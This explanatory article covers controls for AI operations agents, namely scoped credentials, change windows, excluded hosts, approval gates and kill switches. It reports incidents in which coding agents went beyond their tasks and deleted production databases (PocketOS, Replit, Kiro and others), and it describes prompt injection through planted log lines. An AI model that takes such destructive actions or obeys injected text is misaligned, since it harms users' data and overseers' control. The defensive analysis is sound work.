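# Human oversight of AI operations agents: change windows, scoped credentials, excluded hosts and kill switches

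## What does an AI operations agent do, and where can a human intervene?

An AI operations agent is a language-model system that calls tools to investigate running computer systems and, if its permissions allow, change them. It can restart a service, install a patch, edit a configuration file or delete a storage volume. System administrators and on-call engineers have long done this work by hand. When an alarm goes off, they read the logs, look for the cause and fix it, and between alarms they keep the machines up to date. Much of the work affects production, the systems and data that real users depend on, rather than test or staging copies. A wrong command in production can cut off customers or destroy records, and agents with production access have already caused such accidents.

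People supervise these agents mostly with controls that predate them. They decide what an agent's credentials permit, when those credentials work, which machines it cannot reach, which actions need a person's approval, and how to stop the agent if it goes wrong.

### The loop

An invented company has 60 hosts, which are physical or virtual machines. Forty run the application that customers use, 12 are for testing, four hold databases, two hold backups, one is the identity host that checks all logins, and one collects logs from the rest. One agent patches this fleet, and one human operator is responsible for it. The work is dull and never finished. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), published by the US standards institute NIST, describes patching as preventive maintenance and a cost of doing business.

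The operator gives the agent a goal, such as "install this month's security updates". Software around the model puts that goal into the model's context, the text from which it generates its next output, along with a description of every tool it may call. The model then writes a request to call one tool with particular arguments, for example to list the outdated packages on the seventh application host. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the context. The model uses this longer context to generate its next request, perhaps to check free disk space. Later requests might install the updates and then query the error rate. The cycle repeats until the model writes a closing report instead of another request.

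*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a security design for agents on the cluster manager Kubernetes, describes the same loop and some of its consequences. Whatever a tool returns can influence every later choice. The model picks both the tool and the arguments at run time, so nobody has a list of its actions beforehand. Agents also increasingly keep notes from one session to the next, so misleading text can still have effects a week later.

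Fault-finding is less predictable than patching. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, give the example of a service that becomes slow after a routine deployment. The agent looks up recent changes and the service's owner, sends a few queries to distinguish between possible causes, and proposes a remedy, such as switching the new feature off again. Only the remedy, if someone allows it, changes the system.

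### Why an agent is neither a script nor an administrator

A patching script does the same thing every night, so an engineer can read it, try it on a test machine and be fairly sure what it will do on the others. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a fixed pipeline, which takes every incident down the same path, with an agent, which goes back for another observation when the evidence is too thin. That flexibility is the reason to use an agent, but it also means the engineer can no longer be fairly sure what will happen. The agent's behaviour depends on the model, the prompt and everything that enters the context during the task, so the engineer can learn very little from reading its code.

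Outsiders can write some of the text that enters the agent's context. A web server's log, for example, records what visitors typed. An attacker can use such text to give the agent instructions, which is called prompt injection. In one of Podala Narasimha's scenarios, an attacker who controls a single program on the cluster writes a log line telling any agent that reads it to free capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. A human administrator would find the line odd, but a language model may treat it as an order, which the agent would then carry out with its own credentials.

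Better filtering is unlikely to eliminate prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database can keep instructions and data apart because it processes them differently, while a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far and has no such internal distinction. He thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection, and advises them to put more effort into safeguards that contain no language model and constrain what the system can do.

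This advice is a choice about where to draw the trust boundary, which separates components people rely on from components they must check. Podala Narasimha draws it tightly. The model, the agent's process and everything the agent reads are untrusted, while the cluster's control software, the identity provider and the policy checks are trusted. The paper reports no measured attack rates, so it is only an argument about design, but its premise is the same as the National Cyber Security Centre's. It also covers the case with no attacker, where an agent keeps restarting a service when the real fault is in a database the service depends on.

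The other difference from an administrator is speed. Bilal and colleagues observe that an agent follows a procedure similar to an experienced operator's but can repeat it faster across different interfaces. Microsoft says that its Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent finds in minutes the causes of problems that can take hours to find with traditional analysis. Microsoft is describing a product it sells, but few would dispute that the agent is faster.

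An agent that works faster also spreads mistakes faster. Suppose a patch takes five minutes per host, and a bad patch takes fifteen minutes to show up in the error rate. By then, an agent that patches one host at a time has applied the bad patch to three hosts, while an agent that patches ten at a time has applied it to 30 of the 40 application hosts and will finish the rest five minutes later.

### Read access and write access

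Operations staff have always distinguished read access, which lets someone view a system's state, from write access, which lets them change it. Bilal and colleagues base their whole account of autonomy on this distinction, describing each level of authority by an agent's read tools, its write tools, and the checks that no write can bypass. An agent with a write tool is operationally different from one without, even if both use the same model and prompt.

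A useful middle option is for an agent to draft a change and a person to apply it. Podala Narasimha accordingly sorts tools into those that observe, propose or act. On the invented fleet, listing outdated packages is observing, writing tonight's patch plan is proposing, and running the installer is acting. An agent that can only observe cannot itself take the shop offline, but it may still leak a password it finds in a log or reach a wrong conclusion that a tired engineer believes.

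Zhao and colleagues audited 22 published language-model systems for operations and graded each by the strongest behaviour its evaluation had tested, regardless of what its designers intended for later.

| Authority level | What the system does | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Scores or ranks data that people supply | 0 |
| L1, copilot | Retrieves, explains and recommends; a person carries out every action | 14 |
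| L2, read-only investigator | Chooses and runs its own queries, changes nothing | 6 |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepares an action and executes it once a person has approved it | 0 |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Executes reversible actions that people approved in advance | 2 |

The L3 row is empty because none of the 22 evaluations tested an arrangement in which a person approves each change, even though that is what most people imagine when they hear "human oversight".

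Zhao and colleagues also graded the evidence for each system from E0 to E4. E0 is only a concept. E1 is a benchmark, usually with faults the researchers injected themselves, and E2 is an offline replay of past production incidents. E3 is a user study or an actual deployment, which shows that people use the system but not that it improves anything. E4 is a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harm, and it is the only grade that establishes the system's effect on outcomes.

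Neither of the two systems with write access reaches E4. Nissist works from written troubleshooting guides, executes the steps its tooling supports and hands the rest to engineers. It was tested in a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents. STRATUS repairs cloud services, can roll back its repairs and was tested on interactive benchmarks. It offers a guarantee against leaving the system worse off, provided that nothing else writes to the system meanwhile, that undoing a step restores the earlier state, and that the risk of each step stays bounded. The first condition would be hard to meet on a fleet where people and scheduled jobs also make changes.

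Zhao and colleagues found only one E4 result in the wider literature, for Narya, a system that predates language-model agents. Narya predicts failures of cloud machines and chooses from a small set of preventive actions, and there are fifteen months of data on its outcomes in production. Zhao and colleagues attribute the strength of this evidence to how little Narya can do. There is less evidence for agents with more freedom, because testing them properly exposes production systems to the errors being studied.

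A separate count by Bilal and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among 13 operational systems, they identified one copilot, seven read-side analysts and five that could propose or carry out limited changes. Four of those five had executed something, mostly in test environments, but none had gone through the full sequence of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback in an evaluation. Their figure is five rather than two partly because they counted a drafted change as limited write authority and partly because they included computer networks. They did not have two people code each paper independently, so the exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern.

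Both audits cover published work. Zhao and colleagues left out claims that appeared only in marketing, and Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that some companies run agents they describe only in product documents, or nowhere. Commercial practice is ahead of the papers. According to Microsoft's *What is SRE Agent?*, customers can set every tool to "allow", "ask" or "deny", with "ask" as the default. Microsoft also offers a review mode, in which each action needs explicit approval, and an autonomous mode, in which pre-approved sub-agents act on their own. These modes would be L3 and L4 on the survey's scale. Customers can therefore buy agents with a level of authority whose effect on production no audited study has measured.

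### How organisations already control changes

Human administrators break things too, and organisations have long had a routine for changes to production. In Splunk's *Change Management for IT*, a guide from a monitoring vendor, the team first prepares a plan with the sequence of steps, the people responsible, a timeline and a rollback plan for returning to the earlier state if the change fails. The team then files a request. A change authority, the person or group with the power to authorise that kind of change, reviews the request and approves or rejects it. The work takes place in a change window, a period agreed in advance during which the organisation permits changes to production.

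The amount of review varies with the risk. *Change Enablement*, the rules at Metro State, an American university, gives routine low-risk changes a standing authorisation, so they need no fresh assessment each time. Emergency changes get a quick decision and a full review afterwards. For systems that need stricter control, NIST's catalogue of security controls, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, says an organisation must prohibit changes until it receives the designated approvals and must test a change before finalising it.

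This routine suits a monthly patch run, because someone can write down in advance what will happen. If the task is "find out why the site is slow and fix it", nobody can do that, because the agent chooses the fix partway through its loop. The operator can instead authorise a class of actions beforehand or have the agent stop and ask once it has chosen a fix.

### Five places to intervene

On the 60 hosts, the operator can use settings to limit what the agent may do, when it may act and which hosts it may touch. These limits apply even when nobody is paying attention. The operator can also approve the agent's actions or stop it, but both require a person to respond at the time.

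A scoped credential is a key or token that lets an agent take only stated actions on stated resources. The patching agent's would let it install packages from the company's own repository and restart services, but do nothing else. A planted log line might still get the agent to request a disk wipe, but the request would fail. Zhao and colleagues similarly point out that further evidence cannot relax a permission, even if it reduces the model's uncertainty. A policy gateway can enforce these limits instead. It is a service outside the agent that holds the real credentials and checks each requested action before passing it on.

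The operator can also limit when the agent works. A standing credential stays valid whether or not there is work to do, so the agent could use it at four on Sunday morning with nobody awake. The operator can instead make the credential valid only during a change window, say Tuesday from 22:00 to 02:00, and keep the work attended, which means that a named operator is present, watching and able to stop it. Patching the 40 application hosts and four database hosts one at a time, at five minutes each, takes three hours and forty minutes, which just fits in the window. The agent patches the 12 test hosts on Monday, so that a faulty patch shows up there first.

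The operator can limit where the agent can act by excluding some hosts, which means giving the agent no credential for them and no network route to them. The two backup hosts, the identity host and the log host are sensible ones to exclude, because after an accident the operator would need them to restore data, lock the agent out and determine what it did. The agent then handles the other 56 machines, and the operator patches these four by hand.

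An approval gate makes an action wait until a person allows or refuses it. This suits the four databases, where a failed patch could cause data loss. The gate must prevent the action from running without approval. *SHIELDS* (2026) describes a research system for hardening Linux machines in which the repairing agent is instructed to have its plan reviewed by another language-model agent before running any command. The repairing agent is also instructed to go ahead with its best plan after three rejections, so the reviewer can delay an action but not prevent it. A human gate needs an exception for when a database is down and the approver cannot be reached. Operators call this break-glass access: emergency access that skips the usual approval but is short, logged and reported at once.

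Finally, a human can stop the agent. Revocation makes a credential invalid before it would have expired. A kill switch is any means of stopping the agent's actions at once that does not depend on the agent's cooperation, so a chat message asking it to stop does not count. Podala Narasimha's version is a single rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its processes, cuts its network access and closes its open sessions. Stopping the agent does not repair the machines it was changing. An interrupted run could leave ten hosts with half-installed patches if it patches ten at a time, compared with at most one if it patches them one by one.

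## What has gone wrong when agents had production access?

A kill switch only helps if someone can use it in time. In the best-documented accident so far, they would have had nine seconds.

Most of the public cases involve coding agents, which people use mainly to write and run software. A coding agent with production credentials can change running systems, so it is doing operations work even if nobody planned it. AI laboratories also disclosed in 2026 that some of their agents had taken unauthorised actions during tests, but accidents in ordinary use are a better guide to what can happen to an operations team.

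### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for rental businesses, mainly car hire firms. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The database was hosted by Railway, a cloud provider. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published his account the next day, and Railway published its own the following Tuesday.

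In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes an agent doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where a team tests changes before customers see them. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, on Railway. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete storage.

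The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which other software gives Railway commands. The request contained the token and the identifier of the volume that held the production database. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The whole process took nine seconds. It also deleted the volume's backups, because Railway stored them on the volume itself. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old.

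On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company was still billing his newest clients, but their accounts no longer existed in the restored database.

Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway did eventually restore it, and both men said this happened within 30 minutes of their getting in touch, according to Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Both figures are right because the 30 hours are counted from the deletion and the 30 minutes from the conversation.

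Press accounts disagree about how much data PocketOS lost. Leib's article says the company lost three months of reservations, but also that the data has come back. An incident monitor entry, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss" and no recovery. Timing explains most of the disagreement, because Crane wrote his post on the Saturday, when he had only the old backup. Railway's own statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer is running again "with all their data". Crane's follow-up message, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), also says that Railway recovered the data. The three months of reservations were therefore missing for days, not permanently.

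Neither first-hand account quite supports the OECD entry's further claim that the agent was "misinterpreting a routine task". Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody asked the agent to delete anything, and that it chose deletion to get round an obstacle. It went beyond its task rather than misreading it, and clearer instructions are less likely to prevent that kind of failure.

Crane and Railway disagree about the backups and the token. Crane believed that no other backups existed. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" of all customer data at another site, and that the old API route had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane was right that he could not restore the data himself, but Railway could. He also wrote that customers could not limit Railway's tokens at all, but Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one project or one environment. Abdelwahab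 concedes that the easiest way through Railway's setup pages produced a token for the entire account.

Railway then changed how deletion works. Its dashboard already waited 48 hours before erasing a volume, but its API erased volumes at once. Another customer had lost a volume that way on 13 April. A Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. Railway announced the same delay (a "soft delete") for the API in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, and gave the PocketOS accident as the reason. It now also delays deleting the backups.

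With the same token, an agent could still send the same request today, but the customer would have two days to notice and undo it. Crane noticed within ten minutes, so he would have lost only a little time. A company that doesn't monitor its systems at weekends might not notice in time, because a volume deleted on Friday afternoon would be gone by Sunday afternoon.

Railway offers a connection that gives agents a fixed set of tools, but this cannot stop an agent from calling the API directly if it can reach a more powerful token. The PocketOS agent did not use any such tools. It found a token on a disk and called the API with it. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far when he writes that Railway's connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

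### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. The agent began its reply by quoting a rule against guessing, in capitals and with an expletive, and wrote that it had guessed. It then added, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane calls this a written confession and treats it as proof that the agent knew its safety rules and ignored them. Most headline writers did the same.

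The model generated that reply after the event, from a context that included the rules, the record of the deletion and an angry user's question. Given that context, it was likely to produce an apology that went through the rules one by one, whatever had led to the deletion. The model had no separate record of its reasons, and at best could reread what it had written earlier in the session, which Crane could also have read.

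Parts of the confession are still useful because someone can check them. The agent admitted that it had not read Railway's documentation, and the log of its tool calls would show whether that is true. It also admitted that nobody had asked for a deletion, which Crane already knew. But the agent's claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which may be true, is no better as evidence than an outsider's guess from the same log.

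The confession even seems to overstate the offence. The rule it quotes at greatest length forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user requests them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, not git. The rule's intent clearly covers the deletion, but its wording does not, and an investigator who relied on the confession would miss that gap.

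Someone who believes the confession will probably write sterner rules. The token's permissions and the API's behaviour are better evidence, and they suggest putting the limit where the agent cannot ignore it. Crane reaches the same conclusion by the end of his post, where he calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

### Replit and Kiro

Nine months earlier, a coding agent sold by Replit had deleted a user's live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). The freeze was only an advisory rule and did not stop the agent. Reports put the loss at the records of more than 1,200 executives and about 1,190 companies. The agent apologised for a "catastrophic failure", and Replit's chief executive responded publicly.

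The freeze existed only as an instruction in the agent's context, and the agent's access to the database did not change. Organisations also rely on instructions when they announce freezes to human staff, which mostly works because staff understand the consequences of ignoring one. A freeze on an agent needs to disable its credentials.

The second case comes from Amazon, which has far more experience running production systems than PocketOS. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agent decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. One of them said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without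 intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a forum copy of part of the newspaper's article. Amazon would normally require a second person to approve changes, but the engineers involved did not need that approval.

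Amazon rejected the story, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" in a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to view their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it, according to GeekWire. Amazon said that Kiro by default requests authorisation before acting, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper had also described a second incident, but Amazon calls the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

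The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what to call it. On both accounts, an engineer's access was too broad, the agent could use all of it, and no second person had to approve. Amazon is right that the same permissions could have caused trouble with any tool, or with none. But an engineer who has to type a deletion by hand has another chance to reconsider. Railway says in its changelog that people hesitate before a bad command, while an agent goes on to its next tool call. If access controls were the cause, that is also a reason to give agents narrower permissions than the people who run them. Amazon's remedy, peer review, is an approval gate that would have been sensible before December too.

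### Production mistaken for a test copy

In July 2026 a developer lost a database because an AI agent ran an ordinary tool on the wrong one. The only source for the case is the developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retells in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Russian for "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer was reworking some pages of a personal website and connected an agent running Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's production database. He let it run commands and repair problems with the database's structure and content.

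The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database structure. Prisma keeps a folder of migrations, scripts that build up the structure one change at a time. To compare that folder with something else, Prisma can replay the scripts in a "shadow database", a scratch copy that it empties first. The agent ran such a comparison and gave the address of the production database as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied production and began to rebuild the structure from an out-of-date folder of migrations.

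The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost its users, its reviews and nearly 130 entries about the tools it covered. Two tables disappeared entirely because the old migrations had never included them. A few minutes later the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer it had destroyed the database. This admission was more useful than the one Crane received, because the agent volunteered it and reported what had happened rather than why. The developer recovered much of the missing data from backups and other sources, and had to rebuild the rest of the site.

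The command that did this was `prisma migrate diff`. A command named "diff" usually compares two things without changing either. An operator approving the agent's commands one at a time could easily have let it through, unless they read the address at the end and knew what Prisma does to a shadow database.

On 30 July, the same day as Antipov's article, Prisma published *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), which announces that version 8 has no shadow database and no reset command. Prisma may have planned these changes long before. Either way, removing the dangerous operation is a good fix because it protects people who have never heard of the problem.

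Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, had made a similar mistake a few months earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that he was using the agent Claude Code to update a website when the agent began to destroy the live site, including a database with years of course material. Because of a setup error on his new laptop, the automation could not distinguish the real system from duplicates it was supposed to clean up. He recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote afterwards that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and execute the changes.

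### Which measures were missing

The table compares the five cases by which of the five kinds of control was absent and whether it would have acted before the damage. "In time" means that it would have. The entries are inferences from the published accounts, because nobody has rerun these accidents with a control added.

| Case | Scope | Time | Place | Approval | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Missing; in time | Missing; in time only if no change window was open | Missing; in time | Missing; in time | Too slow |
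| Replit | Missing; in time | An instruction only; in time if enforced | Missing; in time | Missing; in time | Unknown |
| Kiro | Too broad; in time | Unlikely to help | In time, but might have prevented the repair too | No second person; in time | Unknown |
| July 2026 database | Missing; in time | Unlikely to help | Missing; in time | Missing; might have let the command through | Too slow |
| Grigorev's website | Missing; in time | Unlikely to help | Missing; in time | Missing; in time if he had read the plan | Too slow |

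Scoped credentials would have helped most. If the PocketOS agent's token could only change domains, the agent would have received an error instead of causing the accident, even with nobody awake to intervene. Excluding production databases would have helped nearly as much, because three of the agents were working on staging, duplicates or a redesign and had no need to reach them. In the Kiro case, the agent was apparently repairing the system that it deleted, so excluding that system would have meant doing the repair by hand.

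Limits on when the agent could act would clearly have helped only in the Replit case. The engineers in the last three cases were at work and wanted the agent working too, so a change window would probably have been open. The July developer was even receiving the agent's progress reports, but that kind of supervision is of little use against a single command that does all its damage at once.

That is also why the last column looks so poor. A person can't read a log line, understand it and revoke a token in nine seconds. Railway's soft delete leaves two days to react, which makes one of the five controls practical, although soft delete is not itself one of the five. For deletions, at least, delaying the effect may be easier than getting people to respond faster.

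### What incident reports cannot show

An accident rate cannot be calculated from these five cases, because nobody has published how many production tasks agents carried out in that period, and the true number of accidents is certainly higher than five. Five accidents would be one in 10,000 if agents had carried out 50,000 tasks, but one in ten million if they had carried out 50 million. Without a rate, the cases also cannot show whether agents are more dangerous than people. Amazon told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish figures that would let anyone check.

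Accidents that a control prevented are even harder to find. When a deletion fails because an agent's token doesn't permit it, the failure is logged as an error and the press doesn't report it. So the public cases come almost entirely from systems where the controls were missing or failed. These cases show how an accident can happen without a given control, but not how often the control works or how much legitimate work it blocks.

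Publicity distorts the sample as well. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, while a customer's loss of a volume eleven days earlier was discussed in a support thread. The cases that spread tend to involve a striking number or victim. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an agent deleting 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes one that reportedly erased a finished season. An incident in which an agent quietly changes a setting and slows a service for a week is less likely to be reported, though it may be more typical.

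Incident databases do not solve this, because they mostly collect press reports. The OECD entry on PocketOS has a summary labeled as AI-generated. The AI Incident Database entry reproduces PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), an article about Crane's complaint. Nearly all the database and newspaper coverage of the accident goes back to one post by an angry customer, so the number of reports does not amount to wide confirmation. Railway's statement is the only independent check on that post, and Railway had its own reputation to protect.

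Incident counts from companies that sell a remedy need the most caution. Madden's post, which promotes the new version of Prisma, opens by claiming that agents keep wiping production databases. Abdelwahab's post discusses the accident and then Railway's own agent products. Neither is necessarily wrong, and both contain technical detail that is hard to find elsewhere. Before using any vendor's total, a reader should check what the vendor counts as an incident, whether it includes near misses, and whether it counts the same accident more than once when there are several reports of it.

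## What should the agent's credentials allow?

PocketOS lost its database through a token that allowed more than its owners knew. The usual advice for avoiding this is to follow the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) contains the classic statement of this principle.

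On the invented fleet of 60 hosts, the patching agent has no reason to delete a volume, create a user account or look at customers' orders. Withholding those rights limits the damage from a mistake or an attack, and doesn't imply that the agent is hostile.

### The confused deputy

Excess privileges are especially dangerous in a program that works on behalf of other people. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and choose a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. One customer chose the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to it, but the compiler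 did, and it overwrote the records.

Hardy rejects two obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to that directory, but someone might have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could check for the billing file's name and refuse to write to it, but the directory held other sensitive files too. He traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own permission and the customer's. A request to open a file didn't indicate which one applied. His solution is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may access a particular object. A customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of the file's name, and a customer without access to the billing records would have no ticket for them.

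An operations agent resembles the compiler, except that any text in its context can act as a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, therefore treats prompt injection as a version of the confused deputy. A planted log line has no authority, but the agent can act on it with the authority of whoever assigned the task.

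### Where trust stops

A simple design rule follows: access should stop where trust stops. A component that people cannot rely on should not hold a powerful credential, and nothing it produces should count as permission. Podala Narasimha's trust boundary, described earlier, follows this rule. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, draw a similar one for agents that manage cloud infrastructure. Their agent can only propose changes, and a trusted service carries them out. On the invented fleet, the boundary would look like this:

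| Component | Trusted? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The model, its context and its saved notes | No | A tool call is a request, which the gateway may refuse |
| Logs, tickets and other tool outputs | No | They can inform a request but cannot authorise it |
| Scripts that the agent writes | No | They run in an isolated environment without credentials |
| Policy gateway | Yes | It holds the real credentials and checks every request |
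| Identity provider, on the identity host | Yes | It confirms which person or program is making a request |
| Permission rules | Yes | Only people can change them |

The gateway must not run on any of the 56 hosts that the agent patches, because an agent that can install software on the gateway's host may be able to read the gateway's secrets. The gateway can also have bugs, and Podala Narasimha lists flaws in the policy software among the remaining risks.

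It is harder to decide whether to trust monitoring data. The component that collects it is outside the trusted core in He and Yu's design, because a compromised source can still send false readings with a valid signature. Suppose the gateway lets the agent patch the next host only if the error rate is normal. An attacker who controls an application host could make it report a normal rate after a bad patch, and the gateway would let the agent continue. The operator could measure errors from outside the host instead.

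Podala Narasimha also recommends splitting the agent in two. The first agent has read-only tools and no internet access. It reads the logs and passes a structured summary to the second agent, which plans changes and never sees the raw text. An instruction hidden in a log then reaches an agent that cannot carry it out. The summary could still be misleading, so the gateway has to check the second agent's requests too.

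### Identity and delegation

An agent should have its own identity. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "principal" for an entity to which a system grants permissions, and describe it as the unit of accountability. If an agent borrows its operator's account, the logs show the operator's name for everything either of them did, and disabling the account to stop the agent also locks out the operator.

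Someone also has to keep the record of that identity up to date. Surapani and colleagues would include in it the agent's owner, the tools it may use and whether it may create other agents. They would require new approval whenever the tools change, because an agent approved for reading calendars gains much wider access if somebody later connects it to email, even though its code is the same. They also warn that cumbersome registration leads people to run agents without telling anyone.

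An agent's identity does not show whose request it is carrying out. Surapani and colleagues compared six kinds of credential, found none sufficient alone, and recommend combining several. An API key works for anyone who has a copy. A workload identity proves which program is running, but not who asked it to act. A token issued under OAuth, a standard that lets one application act for a user in another, can permit `email.send` but usually does not specify the recipient or the purpose.

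Podala Narasimha's design combines the user's identity with the agent's. When a person asks the agent to do something, the gateway exchanges that person's token for a narrower one that names them both. The tool then allows only what both may do:

*effective rights = user's rights ∩ agent's rights*

Suppose a developer may restart the application but has no rights on the four database hosts, while the agent may restart both the application and the databases. If she asks the agent to restart a database, the request fails because she could not have done it herself. The agent may not delete volumes, so a deletion request fails even if it comes from the operator, who may delete them.

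This rule would have protected Tymshare's billing records, but it would probably also have stopped the compiler from writing its own statistics, because customers presumably had no right to change that file either. Agents have similar housekeeping to do, such as saving notes between sessions. They need a separate credential for this work, and the gateway must not accept that credential for anything a user requests.

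Allowing only actions that both the agent and its user have the right to take gives little protection when the user has broad rights. If the agent and the operator may both restart the checkout service, the rule allows a restart requested by a planted instruction that the agent reads while working for the operator. The tool also needs to know who the user is to apply the rule, but Surapani and colleagues describe chains in which one agent gives part of a task to another, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies only the software. Rights should also shrink each time a task is handed on, so that an agent asked only to summarise logs does not inherit the right to change the machines they came from.

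### Roles and arguments

Most systems define an agent's rights with a role, a named set of permissions. A Kubernetes role specifies which operations an account may perform on which kinds of object, and often in which part of the cluster. Podala Narasimha starts agents with read-only roles, which exclude several permissions that an agent could use to gain others. For example, an agent that can run commands inside another program's container can use that program's credentials. An agent that can issue tokens for other accounts can act as those accounts, and one that can edit roles can expand its own.

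Permission to install software also needs careful limits, because packages on an ordinary Linux machine can run setup scripts with full administrative rights. An agent that is allowed to install any package can therefore do almost anything to the host, whatever else its role forbids. Limiting the patching agent to the company's own repository prevents this, provided that the packages are signed and the agent cannot add packages to it.

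Even a carefully written role that allows an operation allows both good and bad uses of it. In Kubernetes, an agent that handles surges in traffic needs permission to scale a service, which means changing how many copies of it run. The same permission lets the agent set the number to zero, which switches the service off.

Podala Narasimha separates them with a rule on the arguments, or details, of a request. The Kubernetes API server, which receives every change to the cluster, checks requests from agent accounts and rejects any that would set a service's number of copies to zero. It accepts other numbers if the role permits scaling. The rule also prevents agents from deleting workloads or changing the parts of the cluster that control it. An agent could still cut a service from 40 copies to one, which could be almost as bad for a busy shop, so an operator who knows the normal load should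 set a higher minimum.

The gateway enforces the same rule before the request reaches the API server. It has more information about the request, including who made it, and can hold the request for approval. The API server repeats the check in case an agent finds a token and bypasses the gateway. In the full design, the tool servers behind the gateway submit the changes, so the rule must also cover their accounts. The sample rule matches only accounts in the agents' part of the cluster, so an operator who copied it unchanged would miss the tool servers' accounts.

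The fleet's gateway can apply similar rules to patching. It can allow an installation only if the package is on this month's list and the host is one of the 56, and allow a restart only if the updates affect that service.

These checks have to cover every way the agent could produce the same effect. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents normally run with all of their user's authority, and that a restriction inside one tool does not apply to the others.

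### Keeping secrets away from the agent

A scoped credential offers little protection if the agent can find a stronger one. Developers often keep keys in configuration files or in environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. An agent that can run shell commands can usually read its own environment variables and any file its account can access, so it may find a key that nobody meant it to use, as the PocketOS agent did.

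*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents running in production at a healthcare technology company where Maiti is an executive. An audit on 11 March 2026 found 12 keys in one agent's shell startup file, including one for GitHub. On two machines, any program could read the file where the agent kept its credentials. The company removed the keys from the startup files and restricted the configuration files to their owner.

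That fix keeps other users out, but an agent that runs as the file's owner can still read it. Maiti also mentions saving backups of the edited startup files but does not mention replacing the keys, so any key left in a backup would still work.

A policy gateway solves this problem better, because the agent never receives the keys. Maiti's version is a small proxy that runs in a separate container beside each agent. The agent sends the proxy a request without a key, and the proxy adds the key, forwards the request to the outside service and returns the answer. It also limits the number, size and destination of the agent's requests. A hijacked agent could still misuse the proxy within those limits, but it could not copy the key and use it elsewhere.

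Maiti claims that the proxy eliminates this whole class of exposure. The design supports that claim for keys that exist only in the proxy, but the company's experience does not test it. The abstract describes the proxy as deployed, while a later section includes it in a target architecture to which the company was still migrating. The 90 days of results are self-reported and come from hardening the earlier machines.

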